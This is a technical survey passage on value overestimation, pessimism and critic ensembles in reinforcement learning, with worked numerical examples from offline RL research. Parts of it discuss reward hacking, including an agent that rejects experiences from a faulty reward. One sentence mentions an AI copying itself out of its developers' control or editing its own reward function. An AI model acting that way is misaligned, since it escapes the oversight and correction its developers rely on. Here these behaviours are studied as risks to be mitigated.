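AI safety researchers disagree about what an agent's pursuit of overestimates implies for more capable systems. Alex Turner argues against building an agent that aims for a high score from a *grader*, any procedure that rates plans. Such an agent benefits from every plan the grader overrates, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to find one. On his view, someone who wanted an AI to make diamonds would do better to train it to value diamonds than to seek high ratings from a diamond-grader. An agent that values diamonds gains nothing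 by fooling its own judgment about what counts as a diamond, because it would end up with fewer diamonds.

Other researchers replied that the designer still has to instill the value, and might accidentally reward plans that produce pictures of diamonds. The agent would then pursue pictures as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds. Some added that any capable planner has to compare options by their predicted results, and so runs some risk of choosing one it has overrated. Turner answers that a sensible agent considers only a few plans and avoids areas where it expects its judgment to fail.

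Actor-critic training supports the first part of Turner's argument. An actor has the structure of a grader-optimizer, and it finds the critic's overestimates without intending to deceive or searching through all possible plans. In the torque example, the actor only had to follow the slope of the critic's estimates. This is also a problem for Turner's answer, because a narrow search doesn't protect against the critic's errors if the search itself follows them.

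But an online critic, unlike the grader in Turner's argument, learns from what the actor does. The tandem experiments show how much this feedback matters. Turner's warning therefore applies most directly to a grader that stays fixed while something optimizes against it.

A recent experiment comes close to testing the alternative, an agent that protects its present values. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that checks surprising experiences before learning from them:

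1. The agent observes a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction.
2. It trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores both copies' behavior using its current estimates of reward and value.
4. It keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

In one task, the agent should push a box up, but a faulty cell gives a bonus of 5 for actions that push the box down. Ordinary Double DQN learned to collect the bonus. The new agent rejected those experiences and kept pushing the box up. In all seven tasks tested, it did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward.

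This shows that an agent's learned values can resist a faulty reward, as Turner's position requires. It also supports the replies, because the values had to be good to begin with. The agent needed initial data free of the exploit, which for four of the tasks the researchers collected in a version of the environment with the exploit removed. They also proved that if the agent's evaluations are never off by more than ε, it will never reject an experience that would improve its true performance by more than 2ε. If ε is 10, however, it may reject an improvement of nearly 20, so the same rule can also preserve bad values when the reward is good.

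### Whether wrong values correct themselves

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) points out that future agents that learn continually from experience would judge new plans by their value function, which may be wrong about anything unfamiliar. In reply to a reader who thought this deserved more emphasis, Byrnes argued that such errors usually correct themselves. If a new plan looks good only because of a mistaken value, the agent carries it out and updates the value based on the reward it receives. Byrnes made exceptions for irreversible actions and for cases where an agent deliberately avoids certain states.

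The evidence suggests that an agent's own experience corrects overvalued actions when their rewards come promptly. This happened with the overvalued machine, and it probably explains why small amounts of self-generated data helped passive agents so much. But the correction is less reliable when the agent learns values by bootstrapping, as the DDPG measurements and the experiments by Kumar and colleagues show.

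The exception for irreversible actions is sound. Suppose an agent values an action at 6 and the alternative, correctly, at 5, but the action destroys the machine, so its true value is −100. Trying it once corrects the estimate, but the agent loses 105 compared with the alternative. In a simulator that restarts, that loss averages about 0.1 per episode over 1,000 episodes. An agent that acts only once has no later choice in which to use the correction. Byrnes describes an AI that plans to copy itself out of its developers' control or to edit its own reward function, and in both cases an update after the event would come too late.

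The exception for avoidance is broad because a low value estimate is enough to make an agent avoid a state, so an error can last without any deliberate avoidance. When an agent learns from its own choices, lasting underestimates are normal among the actions it has rarely tried.

The reader also raised the difficulty that rewards sometimes don't differ between a right value and a wrong one. A person's innate rewards are much the same whether they come to value all sentient minds or only human ones. Acting on either view would therefore not correct it, although the two could lead to very different choices in a future with digital minds.

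Deliberate avoidance can also make an error permanent. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a high reward, but the person has learned to value it poorly, and because they never take it, that value never changes. Some people with an addiction also take medication that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which changes the reward to match the learned value. Most people would call that wise, but a programmer who had written the reward would see an agent that had prevented its learned values from being corrected.

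## Learning from fixed data: how pessimism becomes a preference for the familiar

An offline agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action, so designers usually lower the value estimates for actions that the data rarely include. This prevents large overestimates, but it also makes the agent prefer actions that are common in the data, sometimes regardless of the reward.

### Values for actions that nobody recorded

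Offline learning is most useful where trial and error could hurt people and no accurate simulator exists. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as examples, because the patients and students are part of the environment.

Suppose a maintenance manager always keeps low-mileage engines and always replaces worn ones, which is the best policy in the bus-engine problem. The manager's log then has no record of anyone keeping a worn engine. A neural network will still output a value for that action, by generalizing from the entries it has seen. Suppose the network puts it at 6, when the true value is 4.08. Q-learning then settles on these values:

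| Mileage | Action | In the log | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | Yes | 5.34 | 6.73 |
| High | Keep | No | 4.08 | 6.00 |
| High | Replace | Yes | 4.31 | 5.55 |

The agent keeps every worn engine and earns 2.0 starting from high mileage, although it learned from a manager who earned 4.31. The average TD error on the log is zero, so an engineer would see no sign of the problem in the training statistics. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent receives no new rewards to correct the error in its value estimates, which researchers call *extrapolation error*.

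Learning from complete observed returns would avoid relying on value estimates for unrecorded actions, but it would estimate the value of the manager's policy, not the agent's. Reweighting the episodes to match the agent's policy can correct for this, but it can take an enormous amount of data. If each recorded action was a random choice between two options, a policy that makes 20 particular choices in a row would match only about one episode in a million. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon". This is a large part of why offline methods bootstrap despite the risk.

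Two experiments in 2019 showed how serious extrapolation error could be. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup trained one DDPG agent on the data that another was collecting at the same time. Both learned from the same experience, but the agent that didn't collect the data did much worse, an early version of the tandem result. Training on expert data didn't fix the problem. Their method, BCQ, trains a model to generate actions similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Aviral Kumar, Justin Fu and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its returns were negative while its value estimates were huge, and more data didn't help. Their method, BEAR, restricts the agent to actions that are reasonably likely in the data but doesn't make it match how often each one occurs.

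### Subtracting a penalty where data are thin

BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions the agent may choose. Another approach changes the values themselves. *Pessimistic value iteration* (PEVI), which Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang introduced in 2021, works backward from the end of an episode of fixed length and subtracts a penalty at every step. In a table of values, it computes

Q(s, a) = r + E[ max Q(s′, a′) ] − c / √n(s, a)

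Here n(s, a) is the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the penalty. An action with no records gets the lowest possible value. In the engine example, the agent would therefore replace worn engines, as the manager did.

Suppose a familiar action has 100 records with an average reward of 1.0, and a rare one has 4 records with an average of 1.3. With c = 1, their scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the agent picks the familiar action. It would pick the rare action if that action had the same average but at least seven records. Bootstrapping adds up these penalties along a route. A ten-step route loses 5 points if each step has 4 records, and 0.5 if each has 400. The agent therefore takes the route with fewer records only if its estimated total reward, before penalties, is at least 4.5 higher.

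The penalty provides a guarantee if it is at least as large as the error in each estimate:

1. No policy's estimated value exceeds its true value.
2. The best policy's estimate falls short of its true value by at most twice the penalties along its path. The penalty accounts for one half of this gap, and an unlucky error of the same size accounts for the other.
3. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is at least the best policy's estimate. The chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its own estimate.

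The agent's loss is therefore at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. This guarantee is weak if the data are poor along that path, but they can be poor everywhere else. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning and notes that no method can reliably improve a policy without either coverage or further assumptions.

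### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is impractical when states are camera images or joint angles, because almost no state occurs twice. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from 2020, avoids counting by adding a term to the critic's training loss. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as

½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] + α ( E_π[ Q(s, a) ] − E_data[ Q(s, a) ] )

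The first term fits the usual bootstrapped target. The term E_π[Q] pushes down the values of actions the agent's policy π would choose, and −E_data[Q] pushes up the values of actions in the dataset. These effects cancel where the policy's actions match the dataset's. The parameter α sets how conservative the estimates are.

With a table of values, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

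Q(s, a) = target − α ( π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1 )

where π_data(a|s) is the share of records in state s that contain action a. If the agent chooses an action five times as often as the data do, its value drops by 4α. If the agent never chooses a recorded action, that action's value rises by α. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the adjustment is never upward, and it is zero only if the agent chooses exactly as the data do. CQL's guarantee follows from this. If α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the critic doesn't overestimate the value of the agent's policy at any state in the dataset. It can still overestimate individual actions.

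The cost appears when the data come from a poor decision-maker. Suppose a log has unlimited records of a manager who always keeps low-mileage engines but replaces worn ones only 10% of the time. The rewards are correct, and every relevant action is in the log. If the actor's choices settle where neither action at high mileage looks better than the other, or where replacing looks better outright, CQL gives these results:

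| α | Worn engines replaced | True return from high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 100% | 4.31 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 2.90 |
| The logged manager | 10% | 2.52 |

As α grows, the agent's choices move closer to the manager's habit. PEVI would do better because its penalty shrinks toward zero as records accumulate. CQL's adjustment depends on proportions, so more records from the same manager don't reduce it unless the designer also lowers α.

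### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If an agent prefers the familiar strongly enough, its reward may hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 datasets from the D4RL benchmark of simulated robots and 15 from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks.

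The D4RL scores below are for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic actor-critic method. On this scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and "medium replay" data come from everything such an agent did during training. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2d a two-legged one.

| Dataset | Behavior in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
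|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The first row is the most surprising. Hopper's true reward gives 1 point for every step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The reversed reward punishes staying up and moving forward. Yet the agent trained on it hopped forward, scored more than twice as high as the behavior in its data, and stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. On this dataset, knowing which reward the agent had trained on would hardly help predict its behavior.

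Meta-World gave similar results on some tasks. Episodes there ended when the arm succeeded, and every earlier step had a true reward between −1 and 0, so reversing the reward favored not finishing. On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the reversed reward and 82% with the true one, while a policy that imitated the data succeeded 58% of the time. On a task of pushing an object to a goal, reversing the reward lowered ATAC's success rate from 48% to 27%, which was still above imitation's 19%. On a drawer-opening task, imitation succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards.

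Other failures in D4RL show the limits of the effect. The mixed HalfCheetah data include both mediocre and expert running. Reversing the reward lowered ATAC's score to 41, close to the medium data's average of 40.7, so the agent apparently settled on the mediocre running. The reward still influenced which behavior the agent chose, but only among behaviors already in the data.

CQL's much larger drop on Walker2d's medium data is misleading. It scored 81.4 with the true reward, but 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random ones. For the tests with wrong rewards, however, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot fell. That removal alone was enough to make CQL collapse, since it scored only 2.1 on the edited data even with the true reward. HalfCheetah offers a fairer test because it has no falls to remove. There, CQL's score on the medium data fell from 57.2 to about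 43 with each of the wrong rewards, slightly above imitation's 42.2.

The same editing makes some of the successes look better than they are. On Hopper data from a random policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the reversed one, but removing the falls raised its true-reward score to 18.8. On the medium data, removing them raised that score only from 84.8 to 88.1, so that result stands. The researchers also chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward. They tested a few settings and kept the one that scored best on the true reward, so the tuning used some information about that reward.

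An algorithm can be insensitive to reward without being pessimistic. The Decision Transformer learns to predict the actions that lead to a requested return and has no pessimistic component. It scored between 78 and 81 on the mixed HalfCheetah data with each of the four rewards, probably because it imitated the better behavior in its data.

### The constraint hidden in a penalty

Li and colleagues call the agents' tendency to stay within their data a *survival instinct*. The term refers to the agent's trajectory remaining among recorded states and actions, and doesn't imply a wish to survive. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint:

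maximize the labeled return, subject to never taking a state-action pair outside the data

The "labeled return" is the return according to whatever rewards the dataset contains, right or wrong. The proof runs as follows:

1. The dataset fixes the reward for the pairs it contains. It leaves the reward for all other pairs open, so many reward functions agree with it.
2. A pessimistic algorithm prepares for the worst of these. Its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the data, including those that assign a large loss to unrecorded pairs.
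3. One such function equals the labels inside the data and the labels minus a large number λ outside.
4. A policy that does well under that function must have a high labeled return and must rarely leave the data, because each departure costs λ.

Subtracting λ for each violation is the standard way to turn a constraint into part of an objective, so the function in step 3 represents the constrained problem exactly. Here again, a penalty acts as part of the reward. A more pessimistic algorithm can handle a larger λ and stays more strictly within the data. Li and colleagues proved that ATAC and several other methods have the property in step 2. Their list doesn't include CQL.

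An agent has to plan ahead to stay within the data, because a policy can choose a recorded action at every step and still reach a state where the data ends. This need for planning distinguishes the survival instinct from imitation, and explains how an agent could stay upright twice as long as the one that supplied its data.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is 1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The data come from a mediocre policy. Each recording stopped if the agent touched the lava and otherwise continued until time ran out. If the agent reached the key, it stayed there.

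To see how the values work out, suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and PEVI assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for each step with no data. Leaving aside the smaller penalties for thin data, the two outcomes compare like this:

| Reward in the data | Touch lava at step 5, then no records | Reach key at step 10 and stay |
|---|---|---|
| True | −16 | 1 |
| Zero | −15 | 0 |
| Random, on average | −12.5 | 10 |
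| Reversed | −14 | −1 |

Reaching the key scores highest in every row. Even when touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and touching the key gives −1, the 15 missing steps after the lava outweigh the difference. Runs that wander without reaching the key also score lower because they spread their records over many squares, while the many records at the key keep its penalties small. In the experiment, PEVI learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. The imitating agent failed because it copied common moves without regard to where they led.

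The agent learned from the decision to stop recording at the lava, since these labels taught it nothing about keys or lava. The same is true of Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, so scores in the medium data rise almost in proportion to episode length. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so they contain no such hint, and wrong rewards there generally gave scores no better than imitation. Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* when policies that stay within them and do well on the labels also do well on the true reward. Expert data qualify too, because staying within them requires acting like the expert.

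### What follows when the data are good, and when they aren't

With good data, pessimism protects against a wrong reward. Li and colleagues describe offline learning as *doubly robust*, since either a correct reward or positively biased data is enough for a good policy. In the engine problem, suppose the log comes from the manager who always keeps low-mileage engines and replaces worn ones. The log then contains only one action per state, so an agent that stays within it has to follow the manager's policy, whatever rewards someone assigns to the logged actions.

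The same reasoning suggests that deleting the unsafe parts of the data is a simple way to make an agent safe. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 tasks from a safety benchmark by removing every transition with a safety cost and running ATAC unchanged. By the benchmark's standard, ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best purpose-built safe method for each task was safe on 7, although those methods had the full data and knew the cost limit. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Filtering can help only if the remaining data include a safe way to do the whole task.

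With bad data, the same mechanism can produce the wrong behavior even when the reward is correct. If the engine log comes from a manager who never replaces anything, an agent that sticks to the actions in the log will keep worn engines forever and earn 2.0, however accurately the log records the rewards. This doesn't contradict double robustness, which assumes that the data cover the best policy. But an engineer who has checked the reward carefully may not know whether that assumption holds.

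Now suppose the lava grid is reversed, so that the recording stops at the key, because the task is done, and continues after the lava. With the true reward, reaching the key at step 10 scores 1 − 10 = −9 and touching the lava at step 5 scores −1, so the agent heads for the lava. Engineers avoid this by marking success as a final state, after which no more reward can be lost, and Li and colleagues did so in their Meta-World tests. They note that the original Meta-World environment, which runs every episode for 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, would generally not produce positively biased data. The choice of when episodes end can therefore influence what an agent seeks as much as the reward does.

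Li and colleagues did not train agents on data biased against the task, so their experiments show the benefit of biased data but do not test the harm. They do warn that the bias in real data may conflict with what the user wants. They also warn that an offline agent can pick up social biases from its data, and that relabeling the rewards would not easily remove them.

Both effects are weaker when the data are more varied, because the agent has more ways to stay within the data and the reward has more influence on which one it picks. This probably explains why wrong rewards hurt ATAC much more on Hopper's replay data than on its medium data. Researchers usually assume that an offline dataset should be as varied as possible, which is right when the reward is right, but a narrow set of good examples may be safer when the reward is poor.

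### Tuning the pessimism

Since too little pessimism permits extrapolation errors and too much leads to imitation, recent work has tried to find a better balance. Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but replaces its one-step target with *Peng's Q(λ)*, which averages over returns of many lengths taken directly from recorded trajectories. Longer returns made it unclear which policy a critic was evaluating. For this target there is a definite answer, the mixture

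λ π_data + (1 − λ) π

The critic evaluates the agent's own policy when λ = 0 and the behavior in the data as λ approaches 1. In between, the target already partly reflects the recorded behavior, so a smaller penalty is enough to prevent overestimation.

On 15 D4RL walking and running datasets, CPQL averaged 83.5, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 79.6 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On Walker2d, its scores stayed high over a wide range of α, while CQL's varied sharply. This is a practical gain, but the preference for the familiar remains, and part of it has moved from the penalty into the target. Kim and Oh's bound on the method's loss includes a term that grows with λ and with the distance between the best policy and the data, and they acknowledge that one-step updates can be better when the data are poor.

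*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the pessimism from state to state. The method builds on IQL, which estimates each state's value only from actions in the data. When IQL's setting τ is 0.5, the estimate is the average value of those actions, and as τ nears 1, it approaches the value of the best one. UNIQ raises τ where several value networks agree and lowers it where they disagree, on the assumption that disagreement signals thin data.

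UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger group of critics. UNIQ also subtracts a separate penalty, and no single penalty strength worked on every dataset. In one test, a strength of 1 scored 77.4 on Walker2d's medium data but 13.7 on Hopper's replay data. Upadhyay therefore set the strength for each task, so the method isn't fully adaptive yet.

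The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the main results, UNIQ's score on Hopper's replay data is 101.6, averaged over three training runs. In a separate comparison that used only the first of those random seeds, the full method scored 59.3. If both figures described the same runs, the other two runs would have averaged about 123, which is higher than any score in the main comparison. The scores in the main results probably come from a point in training when performance was higher, which would make the gain over IQL look larger than it is.

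### Learning offline without deliberate pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) questions whether offline agents need a penalty at all. Its first example is a choice between two slot machines, with data only from the first, which pays out half the time. The researchers trained a group of models on these data, and the models' predictions agreed for the first machine but differed widely for the second. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, an agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

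Their alternative is to train one agent to do well on average across all the models. Some of these models make the second machine better and others make it worse, so the best strategy is to try it and remember the result. The agent switches if the second machine is better, and loses a little on those trials if it is worse. In effect, the agent learns offline how to correct its estimates once it can act, which restores the feedback that offline training lacks.

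Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation in longer tasks. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, lets the agent practice in a learned model for as long as the model seems reliable. The value target is an n-step return that combines predicted rewards with an estimated value at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and only 0.08 after 256. As in the experiments by Park and colleagues, a longer horizon reduces the effect of errors in the value estimate, although errors in the model can grow. NEUBAY trains 100 models and ends a practice run when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. Runs often last from 64 to several hundred steps.

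The long runs were essential. On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1. Stopping the runs at a much lower level of disagreement reduced the average to 22.5 and pushed value estimates far above what the agents earned. So overestimation was still a threat, and the long horizon was limiting it, as a penalty usually does. The stopping rule also keeps practice close to familiar situations, though it doesn't lower the value of unfamiliar ones.

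The best pessimistic method in the comparison averaged 83.6 on those 12 datasets, slightly more than NEUBAY. NEUBAY set a new best average on seven of the 33 datasets. Its success depended on the data much as the slot-machine example suggests. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 higher-quality, reasonably varied ones, but on only 3 of 15 narrow ones. On maze tasks with a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best method that also learned a model.

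Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. A mild penalty left the locomotion average almost unchanged, at 80.4, while a heavy one cut it to 57.4. On Hopper's medium data, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. ATAC also did well on these data with a reversed reward, because nearly everything that keeps the robot within the data also keeps it upright. It is difficult to improve on a preference for the familiar when the data are narrow and good.

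Ni and colleagues, like many others in the field, tuned their settings by testing the trained agents in the true environment. A hospital or bus company that had to learn from its records alone could not do that. It would have to choose how pessimistic to make the agent, and so how far the agent departs from the people who made the records, without seeing the results.

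## Groups of critics: what taking the lowest or average estimate does

Many agents train several critics and act on the lowest of their estimates. This limits overestimation in online and offline training, but it also makes the agent avoid states where its critics disagree.

### The lower of two estimates

TD3, the actor-critic method that Fujimoto and colleagues designed, trains two critics that start from different random weights. Both learn from the same target:

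y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state. Taking the minimum fixes a weakness of double Q-learning, in which one critic scores an action chosen using the other. That method works if the two critics' errors are unrelated, but in practice the errors are related because both critics learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. In some states, the scoring critic's estimate is higher than the other's, and double Q-learning then makes the overestimate worse. With the minimum, the target is never higher than a single critic would have given.

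SAC uses the minimum both in the target and in the score that trains the actor. TD3 trains its actor with only one of the critics, though that critic has learned from the lowered targets.

Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out that taking the lowest estimate has the side effect of giving higher values to states whose estimates vary less, because the expected minimum of several noisy numbers falls as the noise increases. They considered this an advantage because it leads to safer policy updates.

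### How the penalty grows with the number of critics

Suppose N critics' estimates of an action's value are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their expected minimum is

E[ min Q ] = m − c(N) σ

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The same constant gave the inflation from picking the best of N noisy actions, and here it works in the opposite direction. It grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so each additional critic adds less than the one before.

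The table applies the formula to a familiar action, on which the critics nearly agree, and an unfamiliar one with a higher average estimate.

| Critics | c(N) | Familiar action (mean 5.0, σ = 0.1) | Unfamiliar action (mean 5.5, σ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.94 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.85 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 4.70 | 3.68 |

With two critics, the agent prefers the unfamiliar action. Increasing the number to four reverses this preference, even though the rewards and average estimates stay the same.

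These penalties also add up along a route. If σ is 0.1 at every state of a long route and γ is 0.99, the route's value falls by about 5.6 with two critics and about 15 with ten. The implied reward is lower by γ c(N) σ each time the agent enters a state where its critics disagree.

Disagreement among the critics is supposed to indicate missing knowledge. Training pulls all the critics toward the same value for actions in the data, but elsewhere their estimates depend largely on their random starting weights. Disagreement therefore doesn't directly measure danger, and a harmless corridor that the agent has never entered can receive as large a penalty as an unexplored cliff edge.

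### Hundreds of critics for offline learning

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tested how well taking the minimum works on its own in offline learning. Its method, SAC-N, is SAC with N critics instead of two. The paper compared SAC-N with CQL on 18 D4RL datasets. The table also includes the paper's second method, EDAC.

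| Dataset | SAC, 2 critics | CQL | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N | EDAC | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 | 65.9 | 10 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 | 101.6 | 50 |
| Walker2d, medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 | 92.5 | 10 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 | 115.1 | 10 |
| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 10 to 500 | 85.2 | 10 to 50 |

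Measurements on HalfCheetah supported the explanation based on disagreement among critics. Throughout training, taking the minimum lowered the estimated values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions, and the difference widened as An and colleagues added critics. SAC-N also chose actions farther from the data than CQL did. Taking the minimum barely lowers the value of an unrecorded action if the critics give it similar estimates, so the agent can depart from the recorded behavior where generalization seems reliable.

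Adding critics to a method that is already pessimistic can make it perform worse. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 critics instead of two, its score on Hopper's medium data fell from 61.9 to 43.7. SAC-N itself did badly on a dataset of only 5,000 transitions from people using a robotic hand to align a pen, scoring 9.5 compared with 25.8 for imitation.

Large groups also require more computing resources. With 500 critics, each training step took about twice as long and used four times as much memory as with two. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large group for stable performance.

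### Why so many critics were needed

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the slopes of their estimates, or how the estimated value changes with the action. Suppose three critics all value a recorded torque at 5, with slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at that point. For a torque 0.5 higher, their estimates are 5.45, 5.50 and 5.55. The minimum, 5.45, is above 5, so the actor moves away from the data. If the slopes were instead −1, 0.2 and 1, the estimates would be 4.5, 5.1 and 5.5. The minimum, 4.5, would be below 5, so the actor would stay where it was.

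With several action dimensions, the critics need to disagree in every direction. If they all value the recorded action a equally and critic j has slope g_j there, the variance of their estimates a distance k away in direction w is approximately

Var[ Q_j(s, a + kw) ] ≈ k² wᵀ Var(g_j) w

When the critics' slopes nearly coincide, their estimates barely vary along at least one direction, so actions in that direction receive almost no penalty. A larger group makes it more likely that some critic's estimate drops along that direction. EDAC instead adds a term to the training loss that penalizes critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. With 50 critics, the score on Hopper's medium data was 7.3 without this term and 101.6 with it. EDAC also raised the score on the pen data to 52.1, but making the term too strong cut the score on Hopper's replay data from 101.0 to 20.6.

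An and colleagues tried simply pushing the critics' values apart on Walker2d's expert data, at three strengths, but either the estimates exploded or the critics severely underestimated values. At the highest strength, the standard deviation of the critics' estimates was 15.1 for random actions and 10.6 for recorded ones, compared with 10.5 and 1.2 for EDAC. A penalty based on disagreement is useful only if the critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions than familiar ones, because disagreement about all actions lowers every estimate.

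Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, reduced the number of critics without a diversity term by training SAC-N on batches of 10,000 transitions instead of 256, with a higher learning rate. With at most 50 critics, this matched EDAC's average of 93.4 on nine datasets, while the original SAC-N averaged 92.6. They found that the critics' disagreement about random actions keeps growing during training relative to their disagreement about recorded ones. With larger batches, this ratio reaches a given level sooner, but the original SAC-N with the same number of critics can also reach it if trained long enough.

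Disagreement among critics can therefore reflect training time as well as missing data. Two agents with the same data and the same number of critics can differ in how strongly they avoid unfamiliar actions because one has trained longer.

### Random pairs from a group of ten

In SAC-N, increasing the number of critics, N, makes the average estimate less noisy but also lowers the minimum. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced REDQ, an online learning method that separates these effects. REDQ usually has ten critics. For each update, it picks two at random and trains all ten on a target that uses the lower of the two estimates. The actor learns from the average of all ten.

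Chen and colleagues proved that if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias of a target depends on M, the number of critics whose minimum is taken, but not on N, the total number of critics. With M = 1, the bias is zero or positive, and it never rises as M increases. If the errors also have an upper limit, the bias becomes negative for a large enough M.

How large M must be depends on the choices available. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the bias in the next state's value, before discounting, is as follows.

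| Critics in the minimum | Two equally good actions | Ten equally good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.56σ | +1.54σ |
| 2 | −0.10σ | +0.67σ |
| 3 | −0.43σ | +0.26σ |

The lower of two estimates is slightly pessimistic in one state and clearly optimistic in another. No fixed number of critics removes the bias in every state, and the bias can change what an agent prefers because it varies between states.

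Chen and colleagues measured this variation. They ran each agent's current policy, compared the average of its critics' estimates with the returns it received, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the errors. They argued that the standard deviation matters as much as the mean.

All the agents in this comparison made 20 updates for every step in the environment. On Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, REDQ underestimated values by a small, steady amount that was nearly the same everywhere. Using the average of all ten critics in the target gave a mean bias slightly closer to zero, but the errors were less uniform and the agent learned more slowly. SAC had large, uneven errors and performed poorly. This fits the view that uneven errors harm learning more than the average error does, although other differences between the methods could also have affected learning.

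After 300,000 steps, REDQ scored 5,369 on Ant and 4,674 on Humanoid. Standard SAC, with one update per step, scored 2,485 and 1,633.

Taking the minimum over the whole group worked badly online. With more than three critics, underestimation accumulated so quickly that the estimates became unstable. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested SAC-N, which takes this minimum, with ten critics and 20 updates per step. SAC-N's final return was below 10 on six of 14 tasks. On Ant, it scored 1, while REDQ scored 4,828.

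Taking the lowest estimate, which needed up to 500 critics offline, was therefore already harmful online with ten. Part of the reason is probably that an online agent can't learn about actions it avoids, whereas an offline agent can't try any actions during training anyway.

### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

TD3, SAC-N, EDAC and REDQ train all their critics on the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that sharing this target can make some estimates optimistic.

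Suppose, for example, that the data contain transitions into two states, A and B, and γ is 0.9. The standard deviation of the critics' estimates is 0.2 at A and 1 at B, and the method subtracts one standard deviation. Suppose also that, because the networks share parameters between states, lowering the estimate for the transition into B by 1 raises the estimate at A by 0.5.

1. The penalty at B lowers the shared target for the transition into B by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
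2. Every critic trains on this target and lowers its estimate for that transition by 0.9.
3. This raises every critic's estimate at A by 0.45.
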